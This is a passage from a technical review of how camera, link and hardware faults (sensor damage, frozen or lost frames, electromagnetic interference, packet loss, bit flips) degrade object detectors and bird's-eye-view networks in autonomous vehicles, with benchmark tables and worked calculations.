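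With a black vertical line through the middle of one camera's images, Disp R-CNN's 3D score rose from 57.9% to 63.1%. Ceccarelli and Secci reject the idea that detectors systematically benefit from faults, and treat this case as a partial exception. The rise may be due to how AP was calculated. Their formula averages precision over 40 levels of recall, but the evaluation software may have used an older version with 11 levels for this detector. Under both of the stronger settings of chromatic aberration, Disp R-CNN's 3D score is exactly 9.09%, or one eleventh. The 11-level version gives this score to a detector that finds fewer than a tenth of the cars but whose most confident box is right. If the software did use 11 levels, finding a few more cars could lift recall past the next level and add five points to the score. One of the dirty-lens settings also raised the same score to 63%, which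 is consistent with this explanation.

### Faults in raw data

*RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) introduces the damage earlier, in the raw camera data. Its benchmark, RAW-Bench, applies 17 kinds of corruption, including several that correspond to hardware faults. It simulates sensor damage with black lines, like those from failed pixel rows or readout circuits, and white dots, like those from hot pixels (photosites that read too high). It simulates chromatic aberration by distorting the red, green and blue parts of the image by different amounts.

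They trained RetinaNet, a detector that draws boxes around objects, on about 2,100 undamaged raw photographs from a Nikon camera and tested it on about as many damaged ones. They also trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on raw photographs from an iPhone. The segmentation network's score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, averaged over the classes.

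| Fault in the raw data | Detection (AP, %) | Segmentation (mean overlap, %) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.7 | 57.6 |
| Vignetting (dark corners) | 87.5 | 56.2 |
| Sensor noise | 82.9 | 32.4 |
| Sensor damage | 80.6 | 34.4 |
| Chromatic aberration | 73.2 | 34.4 |
| Lens out of focus | 38.0 | 37.8 |

On detection, the faults' order of severity partly agrees with the KITTI experiment. Chromatic aberration lowers the score about twice as much as damaged photosites do, and an unfocused lens lowers it more than either. But chromatic aberration lowers the score by only 14.5 points here, compared with 31 to 64 points for the single-camera detectors on KITTI, even in the weaker setting without blur. The detectors, photographs and fault strength all differ, so we cannot tell from these two experiments how much of the gap comes from working on raw data.

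The results in the segmentation column make it hard to rank camera faults in a single order. Sensor noise lowers the detector's score by less than 5 points, but it lowers the segmentation network's score from 57.6% to 32.4%. Differences between the cameras and networks may explain part of this gap. Still, it is plausible that scattered wrong pixels disrupt a network more when it must classify every pixel than when it only has to find a car-sized object. A vehicle that uses one camera for both tasks could still detect cars while failing to identify where the road ends.

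Cui and colleagues also converted the Nikon data to the colour response of two phone cameras, an iPhone X and a Samsung Galaxy S9. The detector lost half a point or less. Small colour errors thus do little harm, at least when they are uniform. This makes the collapse on grey KITTI images look a little more suspicious, although a change of tint is much milder than a loss of all colour.

The choice of ISP affects how much damaged sensor data lowers a detector's accuracy. In a separate comparison, Cui and colleagues trained the detector on data with the same kind of fault as in the test, which alone recovers much of the loss. With a traditional, hand-designed ISP, AP was 0.4 points lower than on undamaged images. It was 2.7 points lower with no ISP beyond demosaicing, and 4.9 points lower with Lite-ISP, a neural-network ISP. The larger version of the detector also lost the most with Lite-ISP.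 An engineer who replaces the ISP therefore has to repeat the fault tests, even if the camera and detector stay the same.

RAW-Bench does not model a whole camera either. Cui and colleagues deliberately leave out ISP faults, and they blur the data after demosaicing. The results in the table come from a detector that received demosaiced raw data without the noise reduction and sharpening that a car camera would normally apply.

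### Newer detectors

The six KITTI detectors date from 2016 to 2020. Newer detectors have been tested mostly with general-purpose image corruptions. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four detectors on everyday photographs with increasingly severe corruption: versions 9 to 11 of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, and the transformer-based RT-DETR. AP fell steadily and in much the same way for all four. Corruptions designed to break up shapes and structure generally lowered AP more than distortions that mainly make a picture less pleasant to look at. This fits the contrast between fringes and dots, where how bad an image looked was also a poor guide to how much it harmed detection.

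*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses the same four detector families and keeps every box with a confidence of at least 0.001. A threshold this low is common when calculating AP, but a car would act only on boxes with far higher confidence. If a fault halves the confidence of every box, the boxes' ranking and the AP stay the same, but half the pedestrians may fall below the car's threshold. AP measured this way can therefore make a harmful camera fault look harmless.

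*Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026), one of the newer tests, ran small YOLO models on a Jetson Nano, a cheap computer with a GPU that a robot might carry. It injected faults and measured how stable the models' detections remained. Stability averaged 89.1% for YOLOv10s and 91.5% for the newer YOLOv11s. Individual results ranged from about 70% to 99% for YOLOv10s and from 76% to 99% for YOLOv11s. The gap between the averages is about half the standard deviation of either model's results, so changing to the newer model matters less than which faulty images it gets.

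Possenti and colleagues note that research on degraded cameras focuses mostly on weather, and that public datasets contain few hardware faults. Simulated data can fill part of the gap. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), for example, describes a dataset of simulated camera faults with masks that mark the broken pixels and lines. Developers can use the masks to check whether a fault detector has found the right pixels.

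### Blemishes and lens quality from the factory

Some cameras are faulty when they leave the factory. If a speck of dust settles on the image sensor during assembly, it is sealed in and casts a shadow on the same spot of every frame. Manufacturers call this a blemish. Unlike dirt on the outside of a lens, which can be cleaned off, it is a defect of the camera. The manufacturer has to set a limit on blemishes that keeps bad cameras out of cars without scrapping good ones.

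Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, tried to derive the limit from a detector's performance. Some of them work for Valeo, which makes car cameras. They model the shadow as a loss of brightness

f = Q · exp(−(r²/2)^P),

where r is the scaled distance from the centre of the blemish, Q the loss at the centre, and P the steepness of the edge. With P = 1 the shadow is bell-shaped, and with a very large P it becomes a disc with a sharp edge. They compared the simulated brightness profile with that of one real blemish and found no significant difference, which is reassuring but does not show that the formula fits blemishes in general.

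They trained YOLOv5, a 2020 detector, only on clean road images so that it would not learn to ignore blemishes. In the first test, they placed a blemish directly on every object. Blemishes up to 10 pixels across made no noticeable difference. A 50-pixel shadow that removed 10% of the light reduced AP by about 0.1%. One that removed 90% increased the share of missed objects by 12.8 percentage points, so that the detector would miss about 43% of cars instead of about 30%. Results for the largest quarter of objects, which are mostly the nearest, changed by no more than 1%.

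Augustine and colleagues derive a critical diameter of 20 pixels from this test. The number makes sense geometrically, because a blemish 20 pixels across covers about 314 pixels, and the smallest quarter of the objects have an area of at most 304 pixels. A well-placed blemish can therefore hide most of a compact object of that size, although a long, thin one would stick out at both ends.

Augustine and colleagues point out that a blemish on every object is practically impossible. With as many randomly placed blemishes as there are objects, only 11.4% of the objects get one, and nearly all of those are in the largest quarter by size, which blemishes affect least. In the second test, they therefore scattered dark blemishes at random until these covered a set share of the image. At 1% coverage, the number of missed objects rose by 0.4 to 1.2% over ten trials, and AP changed by at most 0.31%.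 They also report smaller changes at 0.1% and 0.01% coverage, but those two labels may be wrong, because their worked example for 0.01% covers 9,216 of 921,600 pixels, which is 1%.

These tests suggest that a few specks in random places do little harm, but they all use single frames, and a blemish stays in the same place from frame to frame. Distant vehicles appear mostly in a narrow band near the horizon, so a speck there blocks small objects far more often than one in a random position. On a motorway, a car that keeps a constant distance from the vehicle ahead may have the same blemish over that vehicle for minutes, and a detector that misses the vehicle in one frame will tend to miss it in the next hundred. This camera would pass a limit based on averages over random positions, so a factory could set a stricter limit for the middle of the image than for the sky.

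The same problem arises with lens sharpness. *Automotive mass production of camera systems* (Braun, 2022) discusses how to set end-of-line inspection limits that keep driver-assistance functions safe, including the effect of the windscreen. The camera is fitted behind the windscreen only after it leaves its own factory, so a limit that leaves no margin for the glass may pass a camera whose image is sharp enough on the test bench but too blurred in the car.

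A single measure of sharpness may not be enough to tell whether a network can tolerate a lens. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) compared realistic lens blur, which has a different shape in each colour, with disc-shaped blur of matching strength. For many image classifiers (networks that name the main object without drawing boxes), accuracy differed between these kinds of blur. The KITTI experiment used an even simpler blur, an average over a square. If detectors behave like classifiers here, a factory that sets its limit using disc-shaped or square blur will scrap some lenses that the network could tolerate and ship some that it can't.

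## Experiments on the camera link: lost, frozen, late and damaged frames

In many cameras, the image sensor sends raw data row by row over MIPI CSI-2, an industry-standard connection with parallel data lanes. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) notes that any damage on these lanes passes into the ISP. If the ISP sits in a car's central computer, the raw data first has to cross several metres of cable. Other cameras contain an ISP and a video encoder and send compressed video over a network. The receiver writes each frame into a buffer (memory that holds one image) and attaches a timestamp. Software then passes the newest frame to the detector.

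Five things can go wrong on the way:

| Outcome | Typical cause | What the detector works on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No frame | A broken wire (the reason for several recalls) or a camera without power | Nothing, or a black image that the software substitutes |
| Repeated old frame | The camera stops, but the software keeps reading the last buffer | A sharp image of the past |
| Late frame | A congested link or a busy processor | A correct image of a moment that has passed |
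| Wrong timestamp | Two clocks drift apart, or a lost frame's timestamp goes to the next one | A correct image that the software assigns to the wrong moment |
| Damaged content | Interference flips bits, or packets go missing | A current image with wrong areas |

One lost packet can lead to any of these, depending on the receiver. It can drop the incomplete frame, repeat the previous one, wait for a second transmission, give the lost frame's timestamp to the next frame, or pass on the image with a hole in it. (A helicopter on Mars had timestamp trouble of this kind after losing a single frame.)

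### What a frozen image costs

A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 13.9 metres while its camera image is frozen for one second. If the camera takes 30 frames per second, the car moves 0.46 metres for every missed frame.

Suppose a broken-down van is 30 metres ahead when the image freezes. A second later, the detector still places it at 30 metres, but it is actually 16.1 metres away. The car needs 12.1 metres to stop under hard braking (8 m/s²), so it can still avoid the van if the image returns then and the brakes act at once. If the freeze lasts 1.3 seconds, or 39 frames, the car can no longer stop in time.

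The freeze also makes the speed estimate wrong. Tracking software calculates a vehicle's speed from how its distance changes. In the frozen image, the van stays 30 metres away from a car doing 50 km/h, so the software calculates that the van is also doing 50 km/h, and there seems to be no reason to brake. When the image returns, the van appears to jump 13.9 metres closer within a thirtieth of a second, a speed of 417 metres per second. A tracker that rejects impossible speeds may treat the van as a new object and begin tracking it again.

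A constant delay is easier to handle. If every frame is 0.1 seconds late, the van appears 1.4 metres too far away, but its measured speed is correct, and software that knows the delay can correct the distance. That correction depends on the timestamp. If two frames are 33 milliseconds apart but their timestamps are 43 milliseconds apart, an approach speed of 13.9 metres per second is measured as 10.7. A wrong timestamp also shifts objects sideways when the car is turning. At 20 degrees per second, an error of 0.1 seconds makes an object 30 metres away appear to move about a metre, possibly into the next lane.

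### One wrong bit in raw data

Flipping one bit of an 8-bit raw value changes the value by 1 to 128 levels, depending on the bit's position. For example, 55 is 00110111 in binary, and flipping the first digit gives 183. After demosaicing, the error appears as a small coloured speck like the one from a stuck photosite, but it lasts only one frame.

A raw frame of 1920 by 1080 photosites, at 8 bits per photosite, has 16.6 million bits. If the link gets one bit in a million wrong, a frame contains about 17 flipped bits, each changing a photosite's value by 32 levels on average. That is mild compared with the 500 black dots that lowered the KITTI detectors' AP by at most 4 points.

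But many cameras discard any row that fails its checksum, so the 17 flips remove about 17 rows instead of leaving 17 specks, some of them invisible. Each missing row shifts the colour mosaic by one row, so the ISP misreads the colours from there until the next missing row restores the alignment. If the errors are scattered over the image, about half of it ends up in the wrong colours.

### Interference on a real link

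Researchers have produced this damage physically by exposing cameras to electromagnetic interference. They study the interference as an attack and tune it for maximum effect, so their results show how a disturbed link affects detection, but not how often a car's own electronics would disturb one. Besides the coloured strips from missing rows, interference can leave noisy dots where pixel values are wrong, as *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes.

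*Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* measured the effect of the strips on three detectors. A camera on a bridge over a road took 94 pairs of photographs. Each pair had one photograph with interference and one without, taken as close together in time as possible. The test also used 85 pairs from an earlier experiment in which the camera photographed traffic scenes on a monitor. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, the single-pass YOLOv8, and the transformer-based Co-DETR. All three had additional training on photographs without interference from these sets.

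| Detector | AP on bridge photographs, clean and disturbed | AP on monitor photographs, clean and disturbed | Disturbed images with an error due to interference (bridge, monitor) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.6%, 50.5% | 69.9%, 42.8% | 28%, 41% |
| YOLOv8 | 68.0%, 31.1% | 81.9%, 37.3% | 60%, 61% |
| Co-DETR | 90.3%, 88.4% | 89.1%, 87.7% | 5%, 7% |

On the bridge photographs, interference made YOLOv8 miss 92 objects and report 38 that did not exist. It labelled 34 of these false detections as trucks, apparently because large miscoloured areas resembled trucks. Faster R-CNN missed 35 objects, including 21 people, who look small from a bridge. Co-DETR missed 8 objects.

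The paper attributes Co-DETR's resilience to its transformer design, but the additional training makes this hard to judge. The clean twin of a disturbed photograph shows nearly the same vehicles in the same places, so if the twins were among the training images, Co-DETR may partly have memorised where the vehicles are. Without the additional training, all three detectors lost about the same amount on the bridge photographs: Co-DETR fell from 31.6% to 26.8%, Faster R-CNN from 16.0% to 10.9% and YOLOv8 from 26.9% to 21.0%. Interference still caused errors in fewer images for Co-DETR (42%, against 65% and 85% for the other two), so it probably has some advantage, but a much smaller one than the table suggests.

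*A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024) summarises earlier physical tests that made objects vanish or appear with success rates of 81% to 99.3%.

A checksum only covers damage that happens after the sensor has calculated the checksum. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) disturbed the analogue part of the sensor, where the signal is still a voltage. This produced rainbow-like colour patterns in the pictures, which led detectors to make serious errors. The usual digital checks raised no alarm because the sensor had correctly transmitted numbers that were already wrong.

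### Why compressed video is more fragile

Compression removes repetition, so each remaining bit matters more. H.264, a widely used video format, stores a complete image (a keyframe) only occasionally and stores the frames in between as differences from other frames. It also gives common values shorter codes than rare ones, so a flipped bit can change where one code ends and the next begins.

If four values have the codes A = 0, B = 10, C = 110 and D = 111, the sequence BACAD becomes 1001100111. If the first bit flips, the decoder receives 0001100111 and reads AAACAD. This has six values instead of five, so everything after the error is one place late. In an image, this can spoil a whole region, up to the next marker where the decoder can restart. The decoder then applies the differences in later frames to the spoiled region, so the damage lasts until the next keyframe and moves with the objects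 in the scene.

Compression makes detection less steady even when the video is undamaged. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) tested this by filming motionless models and counting the objects that YOLOv5 found in each frame. By one measure, the count varied by up to 17.4% with compression and 13.0% without it. By another, the figures were 19.0% and 17.4%. A test of packet loss therefore needs compressed but undamaged video as its baseline, so that the encoder's effect is not attributed to the link.

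In *Lost in Transmission*, Chang and Fu (2022) streamed H.264 videos over simulated links based on measurements of real ones. Lost packets smeared colours and produced blocky patches, and low bandwidth cut off the ends of videos. When the missing data described motion, the picture appeared to freeze or repeat. The worst link, modelled on a Wi-Fi connection in Nepal, had little bandwidth and lost 4.77% of its packets. Over this link, the accuracy of a network that names the action in a video fell from 69.4% to 23.4%.

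The experiments did not test object detectors. The closest task was tracking, in which a network follows one object from frame to frame. Tracking accuracy dropped once packet loss exceeded 0.1%. A rough calculation shows why so little loss matters. If a stream has 300 packets and one keyframe per second, 0.1% loss means that a packet goes missing about every 3.3 seconds. The damage lasts until the next keyframe, half a second later on average, so the picture is faulty about 15% of the time.

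Some of the other results are less reliable. A segmentation network's score fell from 96.2 to 14.0, but that figure comes from a single video, the only clip in its dataset that remained readable on every link. Tracking scores went up when the link cut videos short, because a tracker has less time to lose its object. The scoring is also lenient towards delays. Since frames were missing or repeated, Chang and Fu matched each received frame to the most similar original frame and used that frame's correct answers. The network's output for a frozen image therefore counts as correct if it describes the old scene well, even though the same output would be wrong in a moving car.

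Training on damaged video helped little. It recovered 3 points of accuracy at 20% packet loss, but lowered accuracy by up to 3.4 points on a good wired link.

### Six cameras, some of them missing

Some networks merge images from cameras around a car into a single view from above, called a bird's-eye view (BEV), and use it to locate vehicles and pedestrians. In *RoboBEV*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested 26 such networks on altered images from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from cars with six cameras. A longer version of the study, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), covers 33 networks.

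Two of their eight kinds of corruption represent a failed camera or link. In "camera crash", some randomly chosen cameras stay missing. In "frame lost", each camera independently has the same chance of losing its image at every moment.

| Severity | Camera crash: cameras missing | Frame lost: chance of losing each image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 2 of 6 | 2 in 6 |
| Moderate | 4 of 6 | 4 in 6 |
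| Hard | 5 of 6 | 5 in 6 |

These levels are harsh. The published scores are averages over all three levels, across which 61% of the images are missing. The labelled nuScenes frames are half a second apart, so at the hard level of "frame lost", a camera delivers one image every three seconds on average. A real link that carried 30 frames per second and dropped one would leave a far smaller gap.

The main score is the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Half of it is AP, and the other half measures how accurately the network estimates the position, size, direction, speed and state of the objects it detects. The table lists NDS with AP in brackets, both in percent.

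| Network | Uses earlier frames? | All images | Camera crash | Frame lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DETR3D | No | 42.2 (34.7) | 28.6 (11.4) | 26.0 (9.0) |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 version | No | 37.7 (29.9) | 24.9 (9.9) | 19.2 (7.8) |
| PolarFormer, ResNet-101 version | No | 46.0 (39.2) | 31.3 (14.3) | 28.1 (11.3) |
| BEVFormer base, single-frame | No | 41.3 (34.6) | 28.8 (12.4) | 26.4 (9.7) |
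| BEVFormer base | Yes | 51.7 (41.6) | 31.5 (15.5) | 30.2 (13.1) |
| Sparse4D | Yes | 54.4 (44.1) | 28.7 (13.2) | 26.1 (10.5) |
| BEVerse tiny | Yes | 46.7 (32.1) | 31.8 (12.2) | 30.4 (14.7) |
| BEVerse small | Yes | 49.5 (35.1) | 33.6 (11.6) | 24.9 (9.6) |
| SOLOFusion, full version | Yes | 53.8 (43.0) | 38.1 (15.9) | 34.6 (16.7) |

NDS understates the damage. DETR3D keeps 68% of its NDS in a camera crash but only 33% of its AP, because half of NDS is calculated only from the objects that the network detected. On average 39% of the images remain, so about 39% of the AP would remain if objects were spread evenly around the car and the working cameras were unaffected. The measured 33% is close to that, so most of the loss comes from having no view in some directions. A high score on complete images gives little protection, since Sparse4D has the highest in the table but drops to the same level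 as DETR3D.

### When earlier frames help

A network that uses information from earlier frames can, in principle, compensate for a missing image. Xie and colleagues show an example in which two tests, "frame lost" and "camera crash", both remove the front-left camera's image. BEVFormer still detects objects in that camera's view in the "frame lost" test, where it had received an image from the camera shortly before, but detects none there in the "camera crash" test, where it had received no recent image.

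The scores give a rough indication of how much earlier frames help. For most networks that handle each moment separately, AP in "frame lost" is 77% to 82% of AP in "camera crash". The cause of this difference is unclear, since both tests remove the same share of images. But the order of the gaps cannot affect these networks, so the ratio serves as a baseline. With earlier frames, the ratio rises to 85% for BEVFormer, 105% for the full SOLOFusion and 120% for the tiny BEVerse. For Sparse4D it is 80%, so its memory apparently fills no gaps. The larger BEVerse reaches only 83%, although it has the same design as the tiny one, and nobody has explained why.

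Memory can also carry errors forward. BEVFormer with earlier frames scores higher than its single-frame version in every column of the table, but it keeps a smaller share of its clean score in a camera crash (61% of NDS, against 70%). Xie and colleagues suspect that errors build up because BEVFormer keeps updating one stored history, whereas BEVerse uses a fixed number of recent frames and discards the rest. In the 2024 version, they measured the errors inside BEVFormer and found that they grow over a run of corrupted frames but stay below the errors without any history, so keeping a history still seems better than having none.

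BEVerse keeps a larger share of its score with earlier frames than without them. This is only weak evidence for the fixed window, because the single-frame version of the tiny BEVerse scores just 16.0 even on complete images.

SOLOFusion uses history most effectively. Its full version combines a few closely spaced frames with a long history of 16 frames. In a camera crash it keeps 71% of its NDS, more than any other network in the 2023 test. The versions that use only the short or only the long history each keep 65%.

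Intermittent gaps in the images increase the error in speed estimates more than permanent ones do. The full SOLOFusion's average speed error is 0.24 metres per second with all images, 0.32 in a camera crash and 0.53 in "frame lost". In a camera crash, most of the objects it still detects are in view of working cameras, which have an unbroken record of them, whereas in "frame lost" the record of every object has gaps.

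Xie and colleagues tested only missing images. A repeated image might harm a network with memory more than a missing one, because the network shifts its stored history to account for the car's movement and would then combine it with an image in which nothing has moved.

### Preparing a network for missing images

Training networks on the same faults worked well for weather but not for missing cameras. Training on corrupted images raised BEVFormer's NDS from 18.6 to 38.1 in simulated snow, but only from 31.5 to 32.7 in a camera crash. DETR3D got slightly worse at "frame lost". A network can't learn to extract anything from a missing image, whereas the car ahead is still present in a snowy one.

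When cameras overlap, the remaining ones can partly make up for a lost one. *MIC-BEV* (2025), a network for roadside cameras that watch the same area from several positions, became more robust when random cameras were hidden during training. *A Multi-Drone Multi-View Dataset and Deep Learning Framework for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) also used overlapping views. Its detection accuracy stayed above 80% with a quarter of the cameras gone, but with three quarters gone it fell to about 45% in a simple scene and 36% in a complex one. A car's six cameras overlap only at the edges of their images, so they can replace each other far less.

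*$M^2$-Occ* (2026) tries to reconstruct the missing views for occupancy prediction, which divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each is filled, and with what. It also gives results for one missing camera, a milder and probably more common case than any in RoboBEV.

| Cameras missing | Filled or empty: ordinary network | Filled or empty: with reconstruction | Type of object: ordinary network | Type of object: with reconstruction |
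| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31.2% | – | 17.2% | – |
| 1 | 27.7% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 26.2% | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 20.2% | 4.5% | 5.5% |

The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true cells, and those in the last two columns are averaged over object types. With five cameras missing, reconstruction recovers more than a third of the loss in the "filled or empty" score but hardly any of the loss in the object-type score. The one remaining camera cannot show what is behind the car, so the network is probably filling in what streets usually look like. This may get the road and buildings roughly right, but it can't show whether a cyclist is there.

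*ModalPatch* (2026) predicts missing data from earlier frames instead. In tests that dropped camera or lidar data at random, this raised AP by an average of 4.7% with 10% of the data missing and 11.1% with 30% missing. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small correction module to an already trained camera-and-lidar detector. This avoids retraining the detector, but the gain with missing cameras was only 1.2%.

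Lidar protects a detector much better than any of these methods. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, has an NDS of 71.4 with all images and 69.6 in a camera crash. *MambaFusion* (2026) keeps 87.9% of its NDS when all cameras fail. BEVFusion keeps 95%, but this does not necessarily make it the better design, since a network whose cameras add little accuracy also loses little when they fail.

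To test complete camera failure, Xie and colleagues gave BEVFusion black images along with good lidar data, and its AP fell from 68.5% to 62.5%. A version trained on lidar alone reaches 64.7%, so a car with both versions would do slightly better to switch to the lidar-only one when its cameras fail.

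## Experiments that flip bits: memory and calculation faults inside the network

A flipped bit inside the network can change a number by less than a millionth of its value or by a factor of 10³⁸, depending on which bit flips and the number format.

### One bit in 0.5

The 32-bit floating-point format, which much of the research on bit flips uses, works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the fraction. The value is

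±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

For 0.5, which is 1 × 2⁻¹, the exponent bits hold 126 and the fraction is zero:

```
sign  exponent  fraction
0     01111110  00000000000000000000000
```

| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
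| Sign bit | −0.5 |

Six of the eight exponent bits are 1s. Flipping any of them makes the number smaller, so the calculation loses less than 0.5. Only a flip from 0 to 1 can make the number larger. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* that flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits corrupt a network's output more often than flips from 1 to 0.

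The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights of a typical network. Flipping it multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, except that zero becomes 2. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024) notes that the result is infinity if the number was exactly 1, and NaN if it was between 1 and 2. Activations are larger than 2 more often than weights are. In those larger values, the highest exponent bit is already 1, but the next two are usually 0, and flipping one of them multiplies the value by 2⁶⁴ or 2³².

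Lower exponent bits can matter too. Flipping the fourth-lowest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 256. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) describes a network in which this flip could raise any of about 28% of one layer's parameters from below 0.008 to between 1 and 2.

Many small chips instead store weights as 8-bit integers and multiply each integer by a scale. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.5 is stored as the integer 50, or 00110010 in binary. Flipping the lowest bit gives 0.51, flipping the second-highest gives 1.14, and flipping the highest, which carries the sign, gives −0.78. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that no flip changes the integer by more than 128 steps (here 1.28) or produces infinity or NaN. The scale is often a floating-point number, though, and a flip there could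 still multiply many weights at once. That paper's tests leave the scales intact.

Papers disagree about whether integers are safer. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) argues that the scale keeps a single flip from dominating a layer's results, while *BitFlipScope* (2025) argues that a flip does more damage when a weight has fewer bits. Both can be right. Half of the 32 possible flips in a floating-point 0.5 change it by less than 0.002, while half of the eight possible flips in the integer version change it by 0.16 or more, so the typical flip is worse in the integer. But the worst flips, which cause most of the wrong outputs, are far worse in floating point.

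### Weight, activation, arithmetic unit, buffer

The damage also depends on where the fault is. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a grid of values called a channel. Suppose a layer has 64 filters, each producing a channel of 100 by 100 values.

A wrong weight in one filter enters the calculation of all 10,000 values in that filter's channel. It stays wrong until software reloads the weights. If that happens only when the car starts, an hour's drive at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 affected frames. A wrong activation is one value out of 640,000, and if the next layer has 3 × 3 filters, it affects a 3 × 3 patch in each of that layer's channels. The network overwrites the wrong activation when it processes the next image.

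A broken arithmetic unit can corrupt every value it computes, and the chip's schedule determines which values those are. *FAT* (Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues, 2020) describes a design from the chip maker Xilinx in which each unit computes one or more entire channels of a single layer. In the worst case, a faulty unit sets a whole channel to one value. In a second design, the same units compute all the layers in turn, so one fault damages channels in several layers.

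In the Xilinx design, the buffer between two layers passes on results one position at a time, with the values of all channels together. A fault in this buffer can therefore give one position the same wrong value in every channel.

Zahid and colleagues simulated both patterns in small image classifiers whose weights and activations have only one to four bits. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They fixed each channel of every layer in turn at each possible value and measured accuracy. In a network with 1-bit weights and activations, fixing the worst channel, in the second layer, lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 50.8%. Fixing the least harmful channel in that layer at the same value lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. In the two layers with 512 channels each, fixing any single channel lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

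They then retrained the networks from scratch, simulating faults in one layer at a time. Each channel or position in that layer usually had a 2.5% or 5% chance of being stuck.

| Network and images | Stuck part | Ordinary training: accuracy without fault, with worst fault | Training with faults: accuracy without fault, with worst fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-bit weights, 1-bit activations, CIFAR-10 | One channel | 84.6%, 50.8% | 85.1%, 81.3% |
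| 2-bit weights, 2-bit activations, CIFAR-10 | One channel | 88.3%, 68.0% | 89.0%, 86.1% |
| DoReFa-Net, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | One channel | 54.2%, 22.8% | 54.2%, 49.9% |
| 1-bit weights, 2-bit activations, CIFAR-10 | One position, all channels | 87.5%, 64.9% | 88.1%, 86.6% |
| 2-bit weights, 2-bit activations, CIFAR-10 | One position, all channels | 88.3%, 71.3% | 89.1%, 88.0% |

Training with faults took no additional passes over the data, and accuracy without faults stayed the same or rose slightly. It also reduced the backup hardware needed. Designers can protect a network by computing its most critical channels three times and taking a vote. To keep the 2-bit network's worst-case error at 13.84%, they would have to triplicate 278 channels after ordinary training but only 2 after training with faults.

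The fault simulated in training has to match the real one. Dropout2D, a standard training technique that sets random channels to zero, protected against stuck channels about as well as the new method, and its worst case was slightly better in four of five networks. But against a stuck position in the network with 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations, it reached only 82.5%, compared with 86.6% for the new method. Bolchini, Cassano and Miele warn in *Resilience of Deep Learning applications*, a survey of research published up to March 2024, that too many simulated faults can stop the training from converging and that too few may have no effect.

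Newer methods tolerate more damage. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 classifiers that withstand 20% of their bits being stuck with 4-bit weights, and 30% with 3-bit weights. The method moves each weight to the nearest value that the damaged memory can still hold. This requires knowing which bits are stuck, so it suits a chip with manufacturing defects better than one that develops faults in use.

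### How later layers hide or spread an error

Pooling shrinks a grid by combining neighbouring values. In a 2 × 2 block with the values 0.3, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, max pooling keeps the 0.8. A fault that turns the 0.1 into 0 doesn't change the result, but one that turns it into 10³⁸ makes the result 10³⁸. Max pooling removes many errors that make a value smaller but passes on those that make it very large. Average pooling over the same block divides an error in any one value by four, which helps with an error of 0.1 but not with one of 10³⁸.

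The activation function ReLU sets negative values to zero after a convolution, so it removes an error of −10³⁸ but lets +10³⁸ through. An activation function with an upper limit also cuts off large positive errors. ReLU6, for example, turns 10³⁸ into 6, which is still wrong but within the normal range of activations. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* compared three activation functions in a segmentation network, and the version with the hard sigmoid, which has both a lower and an upper limit, was the most robust.

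Setting values to zero can also make an error worse. In *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026), flipping 10% of the bits in one type of weight at a time reduced accuracy most for the weights just before the activation function. That function normally sets more than two thirds of the results from those weights to zero because they are negative. The flips changed the signs of some results, so different positions stayed nonzero.

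Normalisation rescales values to a standard range, and its effect on errors depends on where it gets the scale. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, normally uses an average and a spread that stay fixed after training, so it sets no limit on a huge value. One remedy that Bolchini and colleagues describe is to apply ReLU6 before batch normalisation. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, calculates the average and spread from the current values, including the wrong one. It turns the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 into

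−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34.

If a fault changes the 4 to 1,000, the result is

−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73.

The wrong value is now harmless in size, but the differences between the three correct values have almost disappeared.

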